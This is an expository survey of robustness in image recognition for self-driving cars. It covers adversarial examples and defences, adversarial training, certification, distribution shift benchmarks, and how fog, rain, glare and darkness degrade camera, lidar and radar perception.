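Theorists have proved that robustness can be expensive in data, in accuracy or in network size. Each proof depends on a simplified world.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) models two classes of images as round Gaussian clouds centred on opposite points. The noise in each pixel is large but averages out over the whole image, so a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning a classifier that also withstands small max-norm changes requires at least on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of input values per image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388.

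Photographs do not meet the assumption, because pictures of dogs do not scatter evenly around one average dog and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The result also depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model with two-valued inputs, Schmidt and colleagues showed that rounding each input first removes both the attacker's changes and the need for extra data. But the qualitative prediction that robustness requires more data has held up well. Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones, and several of the best are trained on millions of artificially generated images.

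Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that more data may not be enough to make a classifier robust. Each input in their model has one robust feature, which matches the label y (+1 or −1) with probability p, and d brittle features, which are normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single brittle feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but the sign of their average is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each brittle feature by 0.06 against the label reverses their means, and the accuracy of the average falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the robust feature, with p = 0.95, is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

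The theorem states that any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

Here δ is an error rate, not a change to an image. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, however much training data it has.

The key assumption is that the robust feature is imperfect. In clear photographs it is nearly perfect, since people recognise the objects without using invisible patterns. As p approaches 1, the limit rises above 100% and rules nothing out. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, several times the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images can therefore exist, even if current training does not find it. The assumption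 is more plausible for a distant sign that covers only a few pixels, where the visible evidence is ambiguous.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned to the size of the network. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d inputs each, including some of the random errors in the labels. Then its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change with its input, is at least on the order of

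√(nd/p),

multiplied by the noise level and ignoring logarithmic factors. Fitting the examples at all takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd. The proof assumes noisy labels, parameters of moderate size, and inputs spread so evenly through their space that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of them.

The law is hard to apply here because real photographs are far from evenly spread, although their labels do contain mistakes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images (n), each with 150,528 inputs at the usual size (d), so nd is roughly 193 billion, several thousand times the number of parameters in a standard ResNet-50. But Salvatore and colleagues estimate that photographs in one ImageNet class vary in only about 20 effective dimensions. If that were the right d, 26 million parameters would be enough, about as many as ResNet-50 has.

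Nakkiran's reply includes an example in which overfitting to wrong labels was enough to make a network non-robust, even though the data had no brittle features. He generated all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 to +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 images, wrong labels included, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

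### Adversarial training as a test

Adversarial training changes the objective, so it shows which of these explanations lead to a working repair. In the form that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it minimises the average loss after the worst permitted change to each training example:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

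The procedure approximates the inner maximum by taking several small steps along the sign of the gradient, returning to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. It then updates the parameters on the altered images. Training with ten attack steps takes roughly ten times as much computation.

Early work found that networks trained only against the one-step attack could remain vulnerable to multi-step attacks, which the linear account does not predict. It also found that small networks sometimes failed to learn anything useful under adversarial training while larger ones succeeded, as expected if robustness requires extra parameters.

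Many other defences looked better at first and then failed. Attackers usually search with gradients, so a defence can appear strong by making the gradient useless. For example, if a system rounds pixel values before classifying them, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and the search stalls, although images that fool the network still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless. They replaced the blocked steps with smooth approximations and averaged over any randomness, which broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences both used adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more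 defences, including many that their designers had already tested against attacks tailored to them.

This history led to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks, and also accepts results from attacks tailored to one model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each image set under a max-norm budget.

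| Image set | Budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Best clean accuracy of an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

After more than a decade of work, an attacker can still fool the best model on about a quarter of small, easy photographs with changes that most people would barely notice. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

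Some of the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks comes from comparing different designs. Robust models averaged 7.6 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points below on ImageNet. A few lost no accuracy, and the best beat its counterpart by 0.4 points. The loss looks more like a limitation of current methods than an unavoidable result of robustness, which is consistent with doubts about whether photographs meet the assumptions of Tsipras and colleagues.

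More computing power will probably not close the gap soon. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. They predicted that it would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take an impractical amount of computation. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some permitted changes make the tiny photographs look like something else. The last ten percentage points may therefore reflect flaws in the benchmark more than weaknesses in the networks.

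More training data seems to help less without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers models trained on about a million to billions of images. Under random changes in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 7.4 on average, and a much larger model trained on over a billion images scored 7.5. Random changes are a mild test, but one might still expect a thousandfold increase in data to make a larger difference.

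Adversarially trained networks also confidently assign a narrower range of images to each class. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed a cat, for example. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in about ten. The region of images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" thus extends in nearly every direction, and any photograph of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had smaller regions, down to about 250 dimensions. This correlation is clear, but it does not show that shrinking the regions makes a network robust.

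Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the causal link between superposition and fragility more directly, though mostly in toy models. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, and the small effects add up, much as pixel changes do in the linear account. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units. Increasing superposition generally made the networks more fragile, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they found only indirect evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in such a network.

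### What a certificate guarantees

AutoAttack can show that a network fails, but a network that withstands it may still fail against a stronger attack. A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated bound alters the network's output for a given image.

The method that scales best to large images is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label has probability at least p₁ under the noise, and every other label has at most p₂, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

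R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet images against any change with a Euclidean size below 0.5. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 inputs alters each by about a third of one brightness step. A sticker that shifts 2,500 pixels by half the brightness range makes a change of size 43 or so, far beyond any such certificate. The proof guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if it is wrong. Certifying each image also took 100,000 noisy copies, which a car could not process for every camera frame.

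### Which explanations compete

Most of these accounts can be true together. Brittle features are cues that training rewards and people cannot see, while shortcuts also include visible cues. Underspecification explains why a network that uses these cues can score as well on a test set as one that does not. Tilted boundaries, oversized class regions and superposition are mutually compatible descriptions of the resulting network's geometry.

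Explanations of non-robustness differ on the role of data. If Schmidt and colleagues have identified the main cause, a network trained on enough images should become robust without losing clean accuracy, whereas if Tsipras and colleagues have, the loss should remain however many images it sees. Bunzel found that the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed over the years but not closed, which does not settle the matter. The wide separation between classes in CIFAR-10 favours Schmidt and colleagues' explanation, at least for clear pictures.

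Fragility does not come from the data alone, which rules out the strongest version of the features account. Nakkiran's black and white squares show this, and so do untrained networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proves that for most networks with random weights and layers that narrow towards the output, most inputs have an adversarial example at a distance of about 1/√d of the input's size, where d is the number of input values. For a 224-by-224 colour image, this is roughly 0.26%. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the corresponding claim for convolutional networks, the most common type in image recognition. An untrained network has learned no features or shortcuts, so some fragility must exist before training starts. Better driving data could remove a bad cue, but removing this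 fragility would require changing the network or the training objective.

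## Distribution shift and what accuracy on familiar data predicts

An attacker searches for the input that a network handles worst. Fog, a new city or a new camera also changes the inputs, but these changes aren't chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses. Engineers would like to predict how much accuracy the network will lose under such a change, and the easiest evidence to obtain is its accuracy on data that resembles the training data.

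### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write p(x, y) for the joint probability of an input x, such as a camera frame, and its correct label y. It can be factored in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y).

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same, as with the stop sign in fog.

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. A car trained in Phoenix and moved to Amsterdam meets far more cyclists, even if each one looks about the same. This changes the best answer for ambiguous images. Suppose a blurred shape is 20 times as likely to appear when the person ahead is a cyclist as when they are a pedestrian. If cyclists make up 1% of the people near the road, the probability that the shape is a cyclist is 17%. If they make up 10%, it is 69%.

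In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. For a controller trained by imitation, y is what a good driver would do. A driver who has stopped at a red light may usually turn right when the way is clear in most of the United States, but not in New York City unless a sign allows it. The right action therefore differs for the same picture, and more recordings from the rest of the country would only reinforce the mistake of turning right on red in New York City.

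Moving a fleet usually involves all three. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, points out that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the training data relates to the data in use, since all the labels could swap while the images stayed the same. Under pure covariate shift, engineers can weight each training example by p(x) in use divided by p(x) in training. If fog appears in 0.5% of the training frames and 20% of the frames in use, each foggy training frame gets a weight of 40. Reweighting can't correct for fog if the training set has no foggy frames.

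The chapter also describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on other images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, which the detector had learned to recognize.

### How an average hides a collapse

Suppose a detector is right in 99% of clear frames and 60% of foggy ones, and 1% of the test frames are foggy. Its overall accuracy is

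0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 60% = 98.6%.

The engineers retrain the model. The new version is right in 99.5% of clear frames but only 20% of foggy ones. Its overall accuracy on the test set is 98.7%, which looks like a small improvement. The next month, 20% of frames are foggy, and the new version scores 83.6%, where the old one would have scored 91.2%.

Only the mix of conditions changed that month, which the University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes *distribution shift* call a subpopulation shift. Shortcuts can cause failures that a good average hides, according to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026). Reporting results separately for each condition reveals these failures, but only for the conditions someone thought to list.

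### Simulated damage

A corruption benchmark is a test set made by adding simulated damage to ordinary data. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known one, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five severities, and asked researchers not to train on them. For each kind of damage, a network's corruption error is

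(its error rates summed over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates summed in the same way).

The average over the 15 kinds of damage, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, designed three years later, scores 76.7, but it also makes fewer errors on undamaged photographs, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtracted each network's error rate on undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 scored 105, which means that damage reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Design does make some difference. ResNeXt-50, whose error rate on undamaged photographs is only one point lower than ResNet-50's, scored 88.6 on this relative measure.

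Small changes to the image files can greatly change benchmark scores of this kind. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network on ImageNet photographs with the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise themselves and 10% on the published files, which differ only by JPEG compression that people can hardly see.

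### The same test, collected again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to recreate ImageNet's test set with new, undamaged images. They assembled 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers instructions that closely matched the originals. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, falling from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best model and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet. Chance could explain about one point of the drop.

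An obvious suspect was overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. In that case the newest models should have gained least on the new images. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the scores followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one.

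Recht and colleagues' leading explanation for the drop in accuracy is the way people select images. Each candidate photograph had a selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed a given class. In the main new test set, the average frequency was 0.73, close to the original's 0.71, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. In a second set with an average frequency of 0.85, accuracy fell by 3.2 points. In a third, made of the most frequently selected photographs, it rose by 2.1 points. The labels were correct in all three sets. A driving company whose annotators discard unclear frames could probably shift a detector's score by a similar amount without changing the detector.

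### The accuracy line

Why should the scores fall on a line? Recht and colleagues offered a simple model, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Give each image a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and give each network a skill s. Let the network classify an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Its accuracy over the whole test set is then

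Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy gives a linear function of skill. This holds for any test set of this form, so the transformed accuracy on one such set is a linear function of the transformed accuracy on another.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how generally accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. A fitted line explained 99.6% of the variation for the re-collected ImageNet, 99.0% for CIFAR-10 with simulated fog, and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years. Training on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 data changed a model's accuracy but kept it on the same line.

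They also proved a version for two classes of images modelled as round Gaussian clouds. The shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and adds a push in a random direction. For a linear classifier with many inputs,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before).

With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier that was 95% accurate falls to 87.5%, and one that was 99% accurate falls to 94.8%. The second is still more accurate, but its error rate grows fivefold. The proof assumes that the direction of the push is independent of the classifier. The relation can fail if an attacker who knows the classifier chooses the direction, so the accuracy line can't be relied on to predict accuracy on adversarial examples.

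Accuracy on familiar data also fails to predict accuracy under some natural shifts. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a new hospital. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found. Prediction was also poor when plain Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, where accuracy on the original images explained 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. When the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the figure rose to 93%.

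*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation, so that the models that score best on familiar data score worst after the shift. Driving datasets have both mislabelled frames and plenty of irrelevant scenery, so the same could happen with them, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

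The line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data differs for each shift, and fitting it takes labelled data from the new conditions. To fit the line that predicts a detector's accuracy in snow from its accuracy in sunshine, for example, developers need labelled frames from cars that have driven in snow. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes avoiding the labelling by measuring how often pairs of models agree with each other on the new data and using this to predict their accuracy. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared many methods for predicting accuracy after a shift, found that current ones fail when the groups whose shares change are tied to strong spurious correlations, which is when a prediction would be most useful.

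### Effective robustness

If accuracy after a shift mostly follows accuracy before it, a method that raises both has not necessarily made a network more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = accuracy after the shift − β(accuracy before the shift),

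where β is the line fitted to ordinary models. Consider one network that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still the more accurate after the shift. But if ordinary models with those starting scores fall to 70% and 79%, the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −3.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as simulated fog or adversarial changes, and others used unmodified photographs and video frames from new sources. Many models had learned to withstand synthetic changes, but this poorly predicted how they would do on the re-collected ImageNet. Effective robustness there had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to simulated corruption and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks.

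A likely reason is that synthetic damage changes a photograph's pixels but not its content, whereas photographs from a new source show different objects, poses and backgrounds. A network can learn to ignore blur without learning anything about unfamiliar poses. Still, the benefit of synthetic training sometimes carries over. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, networks trained with varied synthetic changes had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. For a car, simulated fog is reasonable preparation for some kinds of haze, but a good score on simulated fog is weak evidence of how well the car will perform in a new city.

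### What more varied data changed

Training on larger and more diverse data was the only measure that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the re-collected ImageNet, one of the best models had trained on 300 million extra images, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2. When Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. Quantity alone therefore does not seem to improve effective robustness, at least at that scale.

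Miller and colleagues studied pre-training, in which a network learns from a large general dataset before being fine-tuned on data for its own task. For satellite photographs, pre-training on ImageNet raised accuracy before and after the shift but left the networks on the same line as those without pre-training. For wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in new places, it put them on a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions, a change that satellite photographs lack because satellites always look straight down. If so, pre-training should help a car most with things that vary more in web photographs than in its own recordings, such as unusual vehicles seen from odd angles.

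Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10's classes without any training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test than the usual linear trend predicts. After fine-tuning, they matched the trend. Two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match web images with captions, were only slightly above the trend when used without fine-tuning.

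Today's driving systems often start from foundation models, large networks pre-trained on very broad data. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists changing light, weather and sensors among the conditions to which such models must still adapt. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday image change, including JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. The changes altered the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which they summarise images, enough that Liu and colleagues judged the models generally non-robust. Classifiers built on the embeddings also lost accuracy. Fine-tuning the models improved their robustness without making them less useful.

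*Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) gives a more favourable account, noting that studies often find large pre-trained models more stable under shift than conventional ones. Both findings can hold, because a model can be more stable than its predecessors and still not stable enough. The study also notes that pre-training cannot recover information that murky water destroys before it reaches the camera, which is why the researchers added sonar. Fog causes the same loss of information for a car's camera.

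### Are adversarial and natural fragility one problem?

Ford and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are what one should expect from any network that makes mistakes in random noise. Take a linear classifier and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value of an image. If the classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, the nearest error lies at a Euclidean distance of

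−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5 from the original. A network that fails on one in a hundred noisy copies therefore has an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the ratio is about 167.

Real networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues measured both quantities and found that the formula was approximately right for most images. They also used a theorem showing that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Making noisy images safe from small attacks therefore requires reducing errors in noise almost to zero. The link also held in training. Adversarial training improved accuracy in noise, training on noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, and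 several defences that had failed against strong attacks did not improve accuracy in noise either.

The argument is convincing for noise but not for fog. In Ford and colleagues' own results, adversarial training cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with the most severe simulated fog from 76.6% to 44.2%.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained this by splitting images into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture. Random noise contains a lot of high-frequency change, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the low frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noise both train a network to ignore fine detail and rely on the broad pattern, which fog disturbs. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies,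 averaged over five severities.

| Training | No damage | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast | All 15 kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.3% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 79.1% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| AutoAugment (varied image changes) | 96.9% | 78.3% | 88.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 86.1% |

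Adversarial training raises the average in the last column, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would miss the loss of accuracy in fog. Lower accuracy on undamaged images explains only part of that loss, because fog lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 6.3 points and the adversarially trained network's by 14.6. The evidence of a loss is weaker for changes in contrast. On those images, the adversarially trained network averaged 77% in both studies, but the ordinary one averaged 92% in Ford and colleagues' tests and 82% in Yin and colleagues'.

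Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting this to improve its accuracy in fog. Instead, its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not the low frequencies, which carry most of a photograph's content. AutoAugment did improve accuracy in fog, although nobody had designed it for robustness.

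Evidence from natural shifts also suggests that adversarial changes and natural shift are two overlapping problems. Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on their re-collected CIFAR-10 images, and it fell almost exactly on the ordinary line. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks beat the line by 6.7 points on average in one dataset of small changes between neighbouring video frames. But these networks started from such low accuracy that ordinary ones still did better on the changed frames. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds both a trade-off and particular circumstances where adversarial changes to the training data help a network cope with shift. A car maker that adopts adversarial training to protect against stickers therefore has to retest the new network in fog.

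## How weather and lighting degrade perception

A corruption benchmark adds fog to a photograph after the camera has taken it, whereas on a real road, water droplets scatter light before it reaches the camera and also weaken a lidar's pulses. Some information about the scene therefore never reaches the sensor or is lost in its noise, and training cannot restore it. In thick fog, for example, a camera image may show only grey where a car should be. A network can learn to use information that does reach the sensor but looks unlike most of the training data, such as the paler image of a car in light fog.

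A network can still infer parts of a scene that its sensors do not capture. It may estimate a car's position from earlier frames, or fill in lane markings because most roads have them. Training can improve these inferences but not the sensor data behind them, and a network that infers a clear lane because lanes are usually clear will be wrong when a broken-down car is standing in it.

### How far a car can see in fog

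Fog scatters a fixed share of the light over each metre that the light travels. An object's contrast with its background therefore falls exponentially with its distance d:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and β measures how dense the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, visibility is about 3/β.

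In fog with 100-metre visibility, β is about 0.03 per metre, and an object 80 metres away keeps e^(−2.4), or about 9%, of its contrast. A dark car that differs from the background by 100 brightness steps in clear air would differ by about 9 steps at that distance, which a network can learn to detect if the camera's noise is low enough. At 150 metres, the difference would be about one step, which noise and rounding will usually hide.

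Fog droplets are larger than the wavelengths of both visible light and the near-infrared light that lidars use, so the extinction coefficient β is similar for the two. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so when β is 0.03 per metre, a pulse that returns from 80 metres away has e^(−4.8), or about 0.8%, of the strength it would have in clear air.

The two percentages do not mean that the camera copes better, because a lidar can detect very weak echoes. A fairer comparison uses the lidar's range. Even in clear air, echoes weaken with the square of the distance. If a lidar can just detect a certain car at 200 metres in clear air, it can detect the same car in fog up to the distance at which

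e^(−0.06d) / d² = 1/200²,

which is about 48 metres. This is still optimistic, because droplets close to the sensor also reflect some of each pulse, and the lidar can mistake these reflections for objects.

A car's stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t the delay before it brakes, and a its deceleration. At 100 km/h, with a delay of half a second, a car needs about 69 metres to stop on a dry road (a = 7 m/s²) and 110 metres on a wet one (a = 4 m/s²). Fog that leaves an obstacle with 13% of its contrast at 69 metres leaves it with 4% at 110 metres. A car that detects obstacles only within 50 metres cannot stop in time from 100 km/h on either surface. On the wet road, it would have to slow to about 65 km/h.

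Fog hardly weakens car radar, because the radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) cites a radar range of more than 150 metres in fog or rain. However, the long waves also limit the detail a radar can resolve. An antenna 10 centimetres wide produces a beam about two degrees across, which at 100 metres is slightly wider than a traffic lane. Such a radar can detect an object ahead without showing clearly whether it is in the car's lane or the next one.

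### Rain, snow, low sun and darkness

Raindrops are larger than fog droplets and much further apart, so ordinary rain reduces visibility less than thick fog does. Much of the damage to camera images comes from drops on the windscreen, which bend light like small lenses, and from water on the road, which reflects headlights and signs. Lidar pulses that strike a wet road at a shallow angle mostly bounce away from the car, leaving gaps in the point cloud. In *RainSense*, Xia and colleagues (2025) recorded a dummy target in rain of measured intensity. In heavy and torrential rain, the camera images blurred and the lidar returned fewer and weaker points. The radar signal barely changed at any intensity.

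Two showers with the same hourly rainfall can degrade a lidar's data in different ways, because the size and speed of the drops also matter. Data from one kind of rain may therefore be unfamiliar to a network trained on another.

Snowflakes hide parts of objects from a camera and produce false lidar points close to the car. Dry snow has little effect on radar waves, although wet snow or ice on the radar's cover can block them. Snow on the ground covers lane markings and kerbs. A stored map might help the car locate them, but better cameras would not.

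A low sun can overwhelm a camera. Each pixel can record light only up to a maximum:

recorded value = min(maximum, exposure × brightness).

Every pixel above the camera's brightness limit records the same value, so differences between them are lost. A shorter exposure recovers them but makes the dark parts of the scene hard to distinguish from noise. Dirt on the windscreen also scatters sunlight across the whole image. If a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 20 and the road behind it 40, the road is twice as bright as the coat. If this glare adds 200 to both, the road is only 9% brighter. Sunlight also adds background noise to lidar but has almost no effect on radar.

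In darkness, a camera is limited by the number of photons that reach each pixel. A count of N photons varies randomly by about √N, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. A longer exposure collects more light, but at 100 km/h a car moves 93 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs nearby objects. Lidar and radar emit their own signals and work at least as well at night as by day.

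### What driving benchmarks measured

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) applied the 15 kinds of image damage from ImageNet-C to object detection datasets, including street scenes. It scored detectors by mean average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false detections. Standard detectors kept as little as 30% to 60% of their original scores. Two later benchmarks extended simulated damage to detectors that work in three dimensions. *Robo3D* (2023) adds eight kinds of damage to lidar data, including fog, snow and wet ground. *nuScenes-C* (2023) covers both cameras and lidar. In its tests, camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, while detectors that combined the two sensors were more robust.

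Data from real bad weather is harder to collect and label. For *Seeing Through Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera. They trained a sensor-fusion network on clear-weather data and tested it in fog and snow. *ACDC* (2021) contains 4,006 images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night, each matched with a clear daytime image of the same place. The clear image helps annotators label objects they can barely see in the other one, and they mark the regions whose content remains uncertain. These marks roughly show where the image lacks information and where the information is present but hard to use.

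Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) held the scene constant while the weather changed, unlike the natural datasets, in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, published at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference. On a test track in Virginia with towers that produce artificial rain, a car with a front camera approached a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian from up to 250 metres away. The researchers collected 1,231 images on a clear day, a rainy day, a rainy night, and a rainy night under streetlights. They then ran ten publicly available models on the images without further training.

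Their measure is the distance up to which a model detects an object reliably. In each image, they multiplied the model's confidence by its overlap score, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area that the two cover. If y is the result, the reliable range is the greatest distance at which

P(y > quality threshold) > probability threshold.

They averaged this range over many pairs of thresholds. The table gives the averages for the car, in metres, from the five models that draw boxes around objects.

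| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

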